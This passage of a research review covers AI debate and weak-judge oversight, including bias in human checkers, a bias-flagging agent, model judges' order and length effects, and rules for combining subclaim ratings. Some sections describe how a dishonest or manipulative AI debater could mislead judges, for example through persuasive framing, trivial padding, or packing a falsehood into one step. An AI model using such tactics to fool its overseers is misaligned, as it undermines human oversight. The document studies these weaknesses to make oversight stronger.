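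### More research and more confidence in the wrong answer

A judge's own beliefs can also distort how they treat evidence. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this with people checking a language model's answers. They distinguish confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs, from automation bias, the tendency to assume a machine is right and pay too little attention to contrary information.

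They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions over several weeks. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. The participants gave a probability for each answer, read the answer and explanation from OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave their probabilities again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before making a final estimate. They knew the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

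Half the participants also received six questions from the model meant to guide their research. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others (*p* = .19). Neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer from the model. For the twelve questions that the model got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

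The most worrying result is that, on those twelve questions, participants in both groups became more confident on average in the model's wrong answer after researching it. The research still had some value, because participants moved towards the model less when it was wrong than when it was right. Many explained that they had become surer the model was right because they had found nothing to contradict it.

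That reasoning can be sound in a single case. Suppose a judge starts out 75% confident in the model's answer, and that 20 minutes of research turns up contrary evidence for 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The judge's confidence should rise to about 82% if the research turns up no such evidence, even if the answer happens to be wrong, and drop to about 43% if it does. Average confidence in wrong answers should then fall from 75% to about 66%. Recchia and colleagues found that it rose, which is harder to justify.

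This result still isn't conclusive evidence of confirmation bias. People who research the questions the model got wrong may also get them wrong without seeing its answer, for example because the relevant legal exception is hard to find. Everyone in the randomised experiment saw the model's answer, so the experiment couldn't compare them with people who researched the same questions without it. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that ten people who worked without the model were right 73% of the time. However, those ten weren't randomly assigned, and their individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%.

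The longer version also describes an earlier experiment with a more direct comparison, in which 192 people each answered four questions after talking to an older model, GPT-3.5. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. The odds this half gave to the model's preferred answer rose about threefold, compared with fivefold in the other group. Those who read both arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong. However, their overall accuracy was not reliably better, and their Brier score was worse (0.376 against 0.329), because deferring to a model that is usually right is a reasonable policy.

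The claim-level regression could provide a cleaner test. The experimenter would tell half the judges that an AI system had blamed the weld for the cracked bridge and the other half that it had blamed overloading, then have them all read the same debate. *M* would be 1 when a subclaim supported the answer the judge had heard and 0 when it supported the other. A positive β₂ would mean that judges accepted supporting claims more readily, and a negative β₃ would mean that they were worse at spotting false ones among them. Since every subclaim would support the suggested answer for half the judges and oppose it for the rest, differences in difficulty between subclaims could not explain the result. Those differences can be large. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, questions varied almost three times as much as participants did.

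Some of the effect might still be reasonable. If the AI system is usually right, its answer is evidence about the crack and indirectly about the claims that support it. The experimenter could rule this out by telling judges that a coin toss had decided which answer they heard, so that any remaining shift would be a bias.

### Zaman's bias-flagging agent

Zaman proposes trying to catch bias during the debate as well as measuring it. One debater, Alice, is an ordinary model. The other, Eve, has extra training on Psych-101, a collection of data from psychology experiments, and may use persuasive techniques such as framing. Bob, the agent that flags manipulative subclaims, trains on the same data.

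Bob gives each subclaim *x* a risk score, *b*(*x*), based on features *f*ᵢ(*x*) that stand for known biases and weights *w*ᵢ(*x*) taken from research on people. For instance, absolute language might add to the risk. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

*b*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ(*x*) *f*ᵢ(*x*)

If the score passes a threshold (Zaman suggests something like 0.7), Bob either hides the subclaim from the judge or shows it with a warning and asks the judge to reconsider. Zaman hopes this would let judges reach the right verdict in two or three rounds instead of five.

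The proposal assumes that a high score reflects a real influence on the judge, but nobody has tested this. Zaman acknowledges that Bob may flag harmless claims and miss manipulative ones. In the bridge debate, Bob might block "the scan proves beyond any doubt that the weld had a hollow in it" because of its absolute language, although the hollow is real and important. Bob might also let through "The welder held no certificate", which is false and which the judge believed, because it is short and plain.

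All four manipulations in the detective stories produced similar shifts, so there is little reason to expect that the type of bias will predict the size of its effect. Liu and colleagues tested only manipulated dialogues that had passed screening by language models, so we can't tell from their results whether the screening picks out the speeches that influence people. A proper test of Bob would include subclaims with both high and low scores. The experimenter would measure how much the wording of each subclaim changed human acceptance, then check whether higher scores went with larger changes.

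Even accurate flags could make a judge more likely to call any claim false. Misinformation research has examined a similar problem with inoculation, which prepares people for misleading messages by teaching or warning them about manipulation. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* cites evidence that inoculation can make people more likely to call any statement false, so the study used signal detection theory to separate this tendency from a better ability to recognise the truth. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, about a game designed to inoculate players, warns that with certain sets of true and false tweets, response bias alone could make the game look beneficial.

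Warnings from Bob could likewise make a judge reject more false subclaims only because the judge rejects more subclaims overall, true ones included. To test for this, the experimenter could attach warnings to some subclaims at random and fit the same regression, with *M* representing the warning. A useful warning would produce a positive β₃. If it produced only a negative β₂, the judge would be more suspicious but no better at recognising falsehoods. Blocking needs a different test, because a judge can't rule on a claim they never see. The experimenter would have to compare verdicts with and without blocking, and count how many of the blocked subclaims were true.

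## Language models as judges of single claims

Language models are cheap and can run without breaks. They might also judge single claims better than whole debates, since a single claim comes with less text and fewer irrelevant details that could affect the verdict. A direct test would have one model judge the same claims twice, once with only the claim and its evidence and once with the full transcript, then compare d′ and c. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of this comparison.

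### Ruling on one objection

Marro and colleagues judge one objection at a time, a method they call claim-scoped adjudication. It works without an answer key. A round of their mathematics experiment went as follows.

1. One model wrote a question and answered it. The other models could object to the question or the answer, and a single successful objection removed the question.
2. A second model answered the question.
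3. The first model either accepted this answer or raised an objection with supporting evidence.
4. The two models argued about the objection for up to five turns each, and either could concede.
5. The six other models voted on the objection. If they all chose the same outcome, it stood.
6. If they disagreed, a person with a postgraduate degree in mathematics or computer science read the objection, the evidence and the exchange, and decided.

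The judges could rule that an objection was right, wrong or too minor to matter, or that the answer was flawed but not in the way the critic said. That last ruling counted as a rejection, so a critic couldn't win by objecting to a flawed answer for the wrong reason.

The panel unanimously upheld 566 objections to answers, unanimously rejected 10 and passed 44 to people. Marro and colleagues report that all eight models, including the old and weak GPT-3.5, agreed with the human decisions at high rates, and that the rankings barely changed when a model replaced the people. But people had decided only 44 of the roughly 1,900 outcomes behind the rankings, so replacing them could hardly have changed the rankings. The unanimous decisions are also weak evidence of the panel's ability, because a judge who upheld every objection would have matched 98% of them. To measure d′, an experimenter would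 need many more bad objections.

One of the disputed cases shows that a judge can err even when ruling on a narrow question. An answer about a class of mathematical operators called one measure of an operator's size by the name of another. The critic pointed this out, and the answerer conceded. GPT-3.5 voted that the objection was mistaken, even though it wrote in its explanation that the objection was valid. It seems to have given the answerer credit for admitting the mistake.

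In contrasting their method with earlier work, Marro and colleagues argue that judges who decide only whether a specific claim holds are less susceptible to stylistic biases. None of their experiments tests this. A test would have to vary the style of an objection but not its content, or compare rulings on objections with rulings on whole answers. The argument is plausible, because the elegance of an answer has little to do with whether a counterexample refutes one line of it. But style could still sway the judge, since the objection is itself persuasive writing and the judge may read ten turns of argument about it.

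To look for errors the critics had missed, Marro and colleagues took answers that nobody had proved wrong and had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, compare pairs of answers to the same question. It found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was presumably wrong. The contradiction rate was 14% to 18% for pairs with a GPT-3.5 answer, and at most 0.4% when both answers came from the strongest models.

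### Checking a criticism or taking it on trust

Judges in a debate normally rule on the whole answer, but an opponent can direct them to particular parts of it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when having an opponent helps. They used 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a hidden rule from examples of coloured grids. A strong model proposed a solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In consultancy, only the proposer argued for the solution. In debate, a second copy of the strong model also said whether it agreed with the solution and why.

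The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1. For correct solutions, let *P* be the share of accepted solutions that are correct and *R* the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. Then F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Macro-F1 is the average of this F1 and the equivalent F1 for incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate | Judge checked: critic's opening only |
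|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% | 25% |

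The last three columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own. Each figure comes from a review of 51 to 89 transcripts and has a margin of error of 10 to 13 points.

Debate helped the first three judges and made no reliable difference to the other two. In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge kept checking. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues describe these judges as treating the criticism as testimony to summarise. Because a better critic and continued checking were both absent in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show which mattered more. The figures on checking also leave out wrong verdicts and cover checking in general, so they don't show how often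 a judge tested the critic's particular objection.

The team's online account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes an objection that corrected the judge's verdict. The task was to build a tree of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposed program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge rederived it, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

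In a debate judged by gpt-oss-20B, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge made a table of checks, but the row for zero described a special case that the program did not contain. The judge then rejected the objection with high confidence, although it could have confirmed this narrow claim by reading a few lines of code.

Without the rebuttals, the three judges that debate helped saw only the proposed solution and the critic's opening, yet they reached the same verdict as with the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. In this setting, nearly all of debate's effect came from one specific objection. Elasky and colleagues limit this finding to judging at test time, since later speeches might still be useful for training.

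The gain from debate also depended on how well the judge performed without it. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805 but stayed at about 0.84 after debate, so debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

Telling a judge to be more careful did not reliably help either. The original instructions told the 35B judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example. Removing these and two related instructions raised its score after consultancy to 0.774 and cut the advantage of debate to 7.3 points. In a sample of full debates where the judge rejected a solution that both debaters had called correct, it tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes. A judge may do worse by checking claims badly than by trusting a good critic.

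### Errors marked by experts

Elasky and colleagues could test whether a program worked by running it, but this labels only the whole solution. To score a judge on an objection, an experimenter needs to know where the error is. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five collections of long solutions in which experts identified or checked the errors. In one, experts labelled every sentence of solutions in law, surgery and Lojban, the subjects that Recchia and colleagues also used to study confirmation bias. Another contains arguments about whether a computer program is correct, and is the closest of the five to a debate.

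The researchers asked eight models from 2024 and 2025 to judge whether a solution, argument or sentence was flawed, and then to identify the error. A separate model checked whether each description of the error matched the expert's. The table shows the best score on each task, and these scores may come from different models.

| Material | What the model ruled on | Best F1 for spotting flaws | F1 for accepting everything | Errors correctly identified |
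|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Whole solution | 0.94 | 0.44 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science | Whole solution | 0.80 | 0.67 | 69% |
| Theorem-based problems | Whole solution | 0.87 | 0.67 | 87% |
| Programs | An argument about a program | 0.97 | 0.51 | 77% |
| Law | Single sentence | 0.90 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Lojban | Single sentence | 0.90 | 0.55 | 87% |
| Surgery | Single sentence | 0.94 | 0.81 | 82% |

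The rows in this table aren't comparable, so they don't show that models judge sentences at least as well as whole solutions. The subjects differ, and so does the proportion of flawed items. Here F1 treats correct items as the positive class, so a model that accepted every sentence about surgery would score 0.81. The researchers also excluded sentences on which the experts had no majority view, which were probably among the hardest.

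On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at judging whether a solution was flawed, but worse at identifying the flaw.

The hardest test used arguments that reached the right conclusion about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model correctly identified the fault in 40% of them, and human experts did so in 26%. The experts' low agreement suggests that some of these faults are open to interpretation. Such arguments also occur without being planted. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that in pilot debates on olympiad mathematics, models often reached correct final answers through illogical steps, even on problems from the previous few months.

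Recchia and colleagues suggest using the marked errors to find out whether debaters expose genuine flaws or persuade judges with bad arguments. An experimenter could give two debaters a solution with one known error and count how often the critic finds it or invents another, and which of these objections the judge accepts. The sentence labels would also help researchers compare narrow and broad rulings more fairly, by having the same model judge each sentence alone, each sentence with the whole solution in view, and the solution as a whole.

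The labels also have limits. On the medical questions, a single clinician identified only 34% of the errors that a group of clinicians had marked. This could be because one expert misses many errors, or because experts describe the same error differently.

### What the judge needs to see

Taking a claim out of a debate can remove the evidence needed to judge it. For example, the false claim that the welder on a cracked bridge held no certificate sounds reasonable, and a judge can only discover that it is false by looking at the certificate or a register of welders.

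Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much such evidence matters. In one of their examples, a system read three passages about house extensions and answered that they didn't give the cost of adding a second floor, although one passage gave a price range. A model that saw only the answer found no mistake in three attempts, but it noticed the mistake when it also saw the passages.

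Three judges assessed claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Their balanced accuracy was 57% to 59% without the document and 78% to 80% with it, so their general knowledge made up for very little of the missing information. Access to the document made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

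Narrow rulings could have an advantage because a single claim usually depends on only a small part of the evidence. Kumar and colleagues found that showing the judge only the most relevant 11% of a source preserved 98% of its ability to find errors. Numbering the sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised them from 12.4 to 20.9. Somebody still has to select the right passage, and a debater who does so can leave out the sentence that contradicts them, so the judge or the opponent should be able to ask for more of the source.

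An expert's own answer is a poor substitute for the evidence. When judges checked news summaries, adding a correct reference summary beside the original article removed 82% of the precision the article had added. An article can have many correct summaries, and a judge may treat any difference from the reference as an error.

An uninformed judge's mistakes can also do damage when a system acts on them. In one experiment, models revised their responses to follow a list of requirements that the judge couldn't see. The share of requirements they met fell from 84% to 70% after one round of the judge's feedback. When the researchers told the models to revise without giving them feedback, the share rose to 87%.

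Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak work for the company Hosho and privately recorded their predictions before running the experiments. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 50 were right about the direction of the result, but only 32 met the threshold they had set. The large effect of showing the judge the source is much better supported than their theory of why it occurs.

### Order effects, inconsistency and shared errors

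Researchers mostly audit model judges by having them choose between two whole responses. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, used 650 questions with six answers each and had the judge compare every pair of answers in both orders. A consistent judge should prefer the same answer whichever comes first, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. Even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, in which one model had written all six answers.

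Feng and colleagues attribute this to judges applying different standards to different pairs. When the judge first wrote down its criteria for a question, order-related inconsistency fell by 16% and violations of a consistent ranking fell by 11%, so most of the inconsistency remained.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that stronger models were less biased judges but still not neutral. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses. MiniMax-M2.7, a much more accurate judge, changed 14.7%. When the researchers padded responses with meaningless text, the measured bias was 0.547 for the smallest judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

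Model judges share many errors, which pooling their votes can't remove. When the same model voted several times on an adversarial test set, Yang and colleagues estimated that the correlation between its errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. The formula that best fitted their results implies that, for five judges who are each 80% accurate, a correlation of 0.7 cuts the accuracy of a majority vote from 94% to about 81%. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. The unanimous votes in the mathematics experiment by Marro and colleagues are therefore weaker evidence than six independent opinions would be.

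The software around a judge can make it look biased. In a debate experiment by Yang and colleagues, the program recorded a vote for response A whenever it couldn't read the judge's first verdict. The researchers hadn't saved the replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the large change in accuracy after debate came from the arguments. The same mistake could be worse in a claim-level experiment, which needs a dozen readable rulings per debate. If the program counted unreadable replies as accepting the claim, the judge would seem more trusting than it was.

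### Which biases a narrow ruling could remove

A judge ruling on a single claim has no second answer to compare it with, so the preference for whichever answer comes first should mostly disappear, and contradictory rankings should disappear too. Other order effects could remain. If the judge also reads an argument for the claim and a reply, the last speaker may have an advantage, and if the judge works through a list of claims, earlier rulings may influence later ones. Experimenters can address these effects by changing the order and starting a new session for each claim.

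A narrow ruling should also reduce the effect of length, as long as the judge sees only a short restatement of the claim. If the judge never reads the rest of the speech, a good argument there can't make a false claim seem more credible. Both benefits come from hiding the rest of the speech, so they may be much smaller if the judge reads the whole debate and then rules on each claim, as in Zaman's design.

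Judges may also apply one standard more consistently when they only have to decide whether a statement is true. The experiment in which judges wrote down their criteria offers some support for this, but those judges were still comparing whole answers.

Some errors would remain even if the claim were short. A model that has learned that old welds never fail will accept that statement as readily on its own as in a speech. Jargon in the claim would remain unless someone rewrote it. Response bias would probably remain too, and a habit of trusting the critic might. The judge that hallucinated a special case for zero was judging a narrow claim and still didn't check the code.

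A claim judged alone can also lose context it depends on, so an experimenter could vary how much the judge sees: the bare claim, the claim with its evidence, the claim with both debaters' remarks about it, or the full transcript. If d′ is highest when the judge sees the claim with its evidence or with the debaters' remarks, that would support narrow rulings but also show that a judge can be given too little context.

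### Whether to call it cognitive bias

Models have cognitive biases in the broad sense of systematic errors with an irrelevant cause. For example, the order of two responses changes their verdicts on which is better. People behave similarly. When Feng and colleagues gave their test to human judges, about a third of the judges' preferences on the difficult questions were inconsistent when the order changed, a higher rate than for the best models.

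Psychologists use "cognitive bias" to mean more than a pattern of errors, and they usually explain human biases by causes such as limited attention, memory or a wish to protect existing beliefs. A model might favour the first response because of a regularity in its training data or one sentence in its instructions. The Qwen judge that invented counterexamples looked excessively suspicious, but much of its poor performance after consultancy disappeared when the researchers deleted a few lines from its prompt. We wouldn't expect a person's suspicion to go away so easily. A judge that misses a contradiction because it was not shown the source lacks information, which is a different problem from bias.

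Whether to call a model's error a "cognitive bias" matters most when researchers use models to stand in for people. Liu and colleagues screened their manipulated debates with language models before showing them to human judges, which makes sense only if models and people react to at least some of the same things. An experimenter could test this for each manipulation by giving people and models the same plain and manipulated versions of each claim and checking whether the same claims become more believable to both. Without that evidence, it is safer to name a model's error after what triggers it, such as an order effect or a length effect, and to keep "cognitive bias" for human judges.

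## Combining subclaim judgments into a verdict

In Zaman's design, the judge rates the subclaims and then picks the winner of the debate separately. The alternative is to calculate the winner from the ratings with a fixed rule. An experimenter can then trace every wrong verdict to particular ratings or to the rule, since different rules can produce different winners from the same ratings.

### Three rules and one bridge

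Under the weakest-link rule, an argument passes only if the judge accepts every step. If the judge gives ratings instead of yes-or-no rulings, the argument gets the rating of its lowest-rated step. Multiplication treats the ratings as probabilities and takes their product. A weighted sum can count some ratings more than others, and with equal weights it is the average.

Researchers who train models to check mathematical solutions already use such rules. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and a rule then combines the scores into a single number. *VersaPRM* (2025) describes taking the lowest score, the last score or the average. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the probabilities that each step is free of error.

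The bridge judge's slider ratings were 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 for the weld debater's subclaims and 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 for the overloading debater's. The weld debater's 0.8 was for the false story about the certificate. The last column of the table shows what happens if the judge then sees the welder's certificate and lowers that rating to 0.05. For simplicity, the table leaves out the inference steps.

| Rule | Overloading argument | Weld argument | Weld argument, once the judge has seen the certificate |
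|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest rating | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.62 |

All three rules correctly favour the weld at first. But after the judge learns the truth about the certificate, the lowest rating and the product both wrongly favour overloading.

The weakest-link rule and multiplication suit a chain of reasoning, in which every step is needed. But the certificate is a separate reason to blame the weld, and the scan and the position of the crack would still support that conclusion without it. Averaging works better here because one low rating can't ruin the whole argument's score. For the same reason, it scores an argument too highly when a flaw is fatal. *Visual Jev Rewards* (2026), which scores AI-generated images by averaging answers to questions about them, acknowledges that high scores on other conditions can partly make up for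 failing a critical one. A debater could exploit this by adding trivial truths. Four of them, each rated 1.0, would raise the average for the overloading debater's argument from 0.53 to 0.80.

Weights could limit the damage, but someone has to choose them. *ToE* (2026) describes an automated fact-checking system in which a language model splits a claim into two to four subclaims and gives each an importance weight, with the weights adding up to one. Even with equal weights, the influence of each part of an argument depends on how finely someone splits it. Dividing the scan into three subclaims would raise its share of the weld argument's average from one third to three fifths.

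The right rule also depends on what the result is for. *AgentV-RL* (2026) checks each mathematical solution twice, once forwards and once backwards. To choose the best of several solutions, it averages the confidence scores from the two checks. To decide whether a solution needs revising, it counts the solution as correct only if both checks pass it. An average may be enough to judge which debater did better, but it is a poor way to certify that an argument has no serious flaw.

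### What a product of ratings means

If the judge rates each step on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, the product of the ratings is the probability that the whole argument is sound. If the judge rates each step separately, the product equals that probability only when the steps are independent. A low product doesn't mean that the root claim is false, because the claim may be true for reasons the debater didn't give.

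Subclaim ratings are also suitable for multiplying only if the judge was asked about each subclaim and not about who is winning. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes scoring whether a step is correct from estimating the chance of reaching the right final answer from that step. Multiplying estimates of the second kind counts the same doubt repeatedly. Suppose a judge hears five steps and says after each one that the weld is 80% likely to be at fault. The product is 33%, although the judge's estimate was 80% throughout.

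Engineers face a similar problem with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. When every reasoning step is deductive, *Assurance 2.0* (2020) multiplies together the confidence levels of the claims. When some steps are not deductive, it more cautiously adds up the doubt in each claim and subtracts the total from 100%. For five claims at 90% confidence each, multiplying gives 59% and subtracting the doubts gives 50%. For ten such claims, the results are 35% and zero.

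*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a later version of this method to a hypothetical argument that an AI system poses no risk from new kinds of cyberattack. The argument claims in part that the developer can detect an attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three subclaims cover the stages of the response, but they imply the conclusion only if the stages follow one another without delay. The method makes that assumption a separate claim so that reviewers can question it. The bridge calculation also needs a separate claim for its assumption that a hollow of that size matters. If the judge is 90% sure of the crack's position and 90% sure of the scan, but only 70% sure of that assumption, the product falls from 0.81 to 0.57.

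The same paper cites interviews with 19 safety-case practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of calculating confidence and one had a positive view. It also reports that the method's developers consider the results useful for comparing arguments but not as absolute probabilities. Judging a debate only requires a comparison, but multiplying the ratings unfairly penalizes a debater who sets out more steps. Two steps each rated 0.8 give 0.64, while five steps each rated 0.9 give 0.59, so the debater with the better-supported steps loses.

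The geometric mean, which *Grounding the Score* (2026) uses to rank solutions, corrects for length by taking the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores. But it rewards padding again. Four steps rated 0.9 and one rated 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.58, and adding fifteen more steps rated 0.9 raises it to 0.81.

### Longer arguments

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of valid steps and 30% of invalid ones, and each ruling is independent of the others. Under the weakest-link rule, a sound five-step argument passes with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. A five-step argument with one invalid step passes with probability 0.9⁴ × 0.3, or 20%. The table assumes equal numbers of both kinds of argument.

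| Steps | Sound arguments accepted (recall) | Arguments with one bad step accepted | Accepted arguments that are sound (precision) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 75% | 80% |
| 5 | 59% | 20% | 75% | 70% |
| 10 | 35% | 12% | 75% | 62% |

Each extra valid step reduces both acceptance rates by a tenth, so precision stays at 75% while recall keeps falling. To accept 90% of sound arguments, the judge would have to accept about 98% of the valid steps in a five-step argument and 99% in a ten-step one. Splitting an argument into smaller steps therefore only helps if the smaller steps are much easier to judge.

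The rule works better against arguments with several flaws. A five-step argument with two bad steps passes only 7% of the time, which raises precision to 90%. A careful liar would put the whole falsehood into one step and keep the argument short. An honest debater also gains from fewer steps, so if the debaters split their own arguments into steps, both have a reason to pack as much as possible into each one.

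In a debate, the rule applies to two arguments. Suppose each has five steps, and the honest debater's argument is sound while the opponent's has one bad step. Only the honest argument passes in 47% of debates, and only the opponent's passes in 8%. In the other 45%, both pass or neither does, so the rule needs a tiebreak. When exactly one argument passes, it is the honest one 85% of the time.

One way to save the weld debater's case is to treat the certificate as a separate argument and accept the root claim if any complete argument for it passes. The false story about the certificate would then not count against the real evidence. But this also gives a dishonest debater more chances. With three separate five-step arguments, each with one bad step, there is a 48% chance that at least one passes.

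### When judgments depend on each other

The figures so far assume that the judge's mistakes on different steps are independent. If they aren't, the same acceptance rates of 90% and 30% could let a sound five-step argument pass as often as 90% of the time, if the mistakes all fall on the same arguments, or as rarely as 50%, if no two fall on the same argument. An argument with one bad step could pass anywhere from 0% to 30% of the time. Precision could therefore be anything from 62.5% to 100%.

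Differences between judges are a likely source of dependence. Suppose half the judges are trusting and accept every valid step and 50% of invalid ones. The other half are strict and accept 80% of valid steps and 10% of invalid ones. The averages are still 90% and 30%, but now one judge rules on every step of an argument.

| Steps | Sound arguments accepted | Arguments with one bad step accepted | Precision |
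|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 5 | 66% | 27% | 71% |
| 10 | 55% | 26% | 68% |

More sound arguments pass than before, but precision now falls as arguments get longer. Strict judges reject almost nine in ten sound ten-step arguments, so nearly all acceptances come from trusting judges, who are worse at spotting a bad step.

Giving each step to a different, randomly chosen judge would bring precision back to 75% and stop one judge's mistake from spreading to later steps. But it wouldn't help with a step that misleads nearly everyone.

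### Voting on steps or on the conclusion

When several judges rule on the same argument, someone also has to decide whether to pool their votes on each premise or on the conclusion. Suppose the weld argument needs two premises, that the hollow was there before the crack and that it was large enough to matter. One judge accepts only the first premise, another accepts only the second, and a third accepts both. Two of the three judges accept each premise, so a vote on the premises supports the argument. But only one judge accepts both, so a vote on the conclusion rejects it. Legal scholars call this conflict the doctrinal paradox.

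Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, calculated how often each kind of vote gives the wrong result. Their model assumes the judges are independent and that each is equally good at judging both premises. The table gives some of their results for eleven judges. Its last two columns cover cases in which one premise is true and the other false.

| Judge's accuracy on each premise | Both premises true: accepted by voting on premises | Both premises true: accepted by voting on the conclusion | One premise false: accepted by voting on premises | One premise false: accepted by voting on the conclusion |
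|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 17% | 19% | 3% |
| 70% | 85% | 47% | 7% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 83% | 1% | 0.4% |

Voting on the premises leads judges to accept far more true conclusions than voting on the conclusion does, and somewhat more false ones. If both kinds of error matter equally, voting on the premises is always better in this model. If accepting a false conclusion is three times as bad as rejecting a true one, voting on the conclusion is better for judges who are 60% accurate on each premise, but voting on the premises is already better at 65%.

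Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz reach a similar result in a 2001 conference paper, *Democracy and Argument*, and also ask whether the group is right for the right reasons. By that standard, voting on the premises always does better. If a majority judges both premises correctly, then each premise has a correct majority, but each premise can also have a correct majority made up of different people.

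Voting on the conclusion can still produce more correct verdicts when there are few judges, they are not very accurate, and the conclusion is usually false, because it more often reaches the right verdict through mistaken judgments of the premises. If one premise is true and the other is false, a judge who gets both wrong still votes correctly against the conclusion.

Bovens and Rabinowicz also point out that the result of voting on premises depends on how finely the premises are split. Suppose one judge thinks damp caused the hollow in the weld, another thinks impure metal did, and a third accepts neither explanation. The judges would reject each explanation two to one if they voted on them separately, but they would accept the single subclaim "either damp or impure metal caused the hollow" two to one. The choice between one subclaim and two can therefore change the verdict even if no judge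 changes their mind.

### Ought's experiment with film reviews

William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought ran the most direct test of stepwise judging, published as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). They wanted to know whether people who each see only a small part of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true.

For each trial, an expert read a randomly chosen film review from a collection under the critic Roger Ebert's name. The expert wrote a root claim about the review, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations", that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built a claim tree, which arranges the root claim and its supporting subclaims and evidence in levels. A second expert read the review and added rebuttals, quotations meant to undermine each step.

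Each tree had a depth of 0, 1 or 2. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they also saw supporting quotations and rebuttals. At depth 2, the expert divided the argument into subclaims, which produced 4.2 steps per tree on average, and each judge saw only one step. Some judges saw one subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the root claim with its subclaims and rebuttals and estimated how likely the root claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true.

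At least four people judged each step, and the step passed if a chosen percentile of their estimates was above a threshold. For example, the 25th percentile of the estimates 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%. The researchers then applied the weakest-link rule to the whole tree.

They made 51 trees and analysed the 49 that had enough judgments, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones.

| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | True root claims accepted | False root claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
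|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, although Ought says the analysis covers 49. The difference is too small to matter much, but it means the three depths don't cover exactly the same trees.

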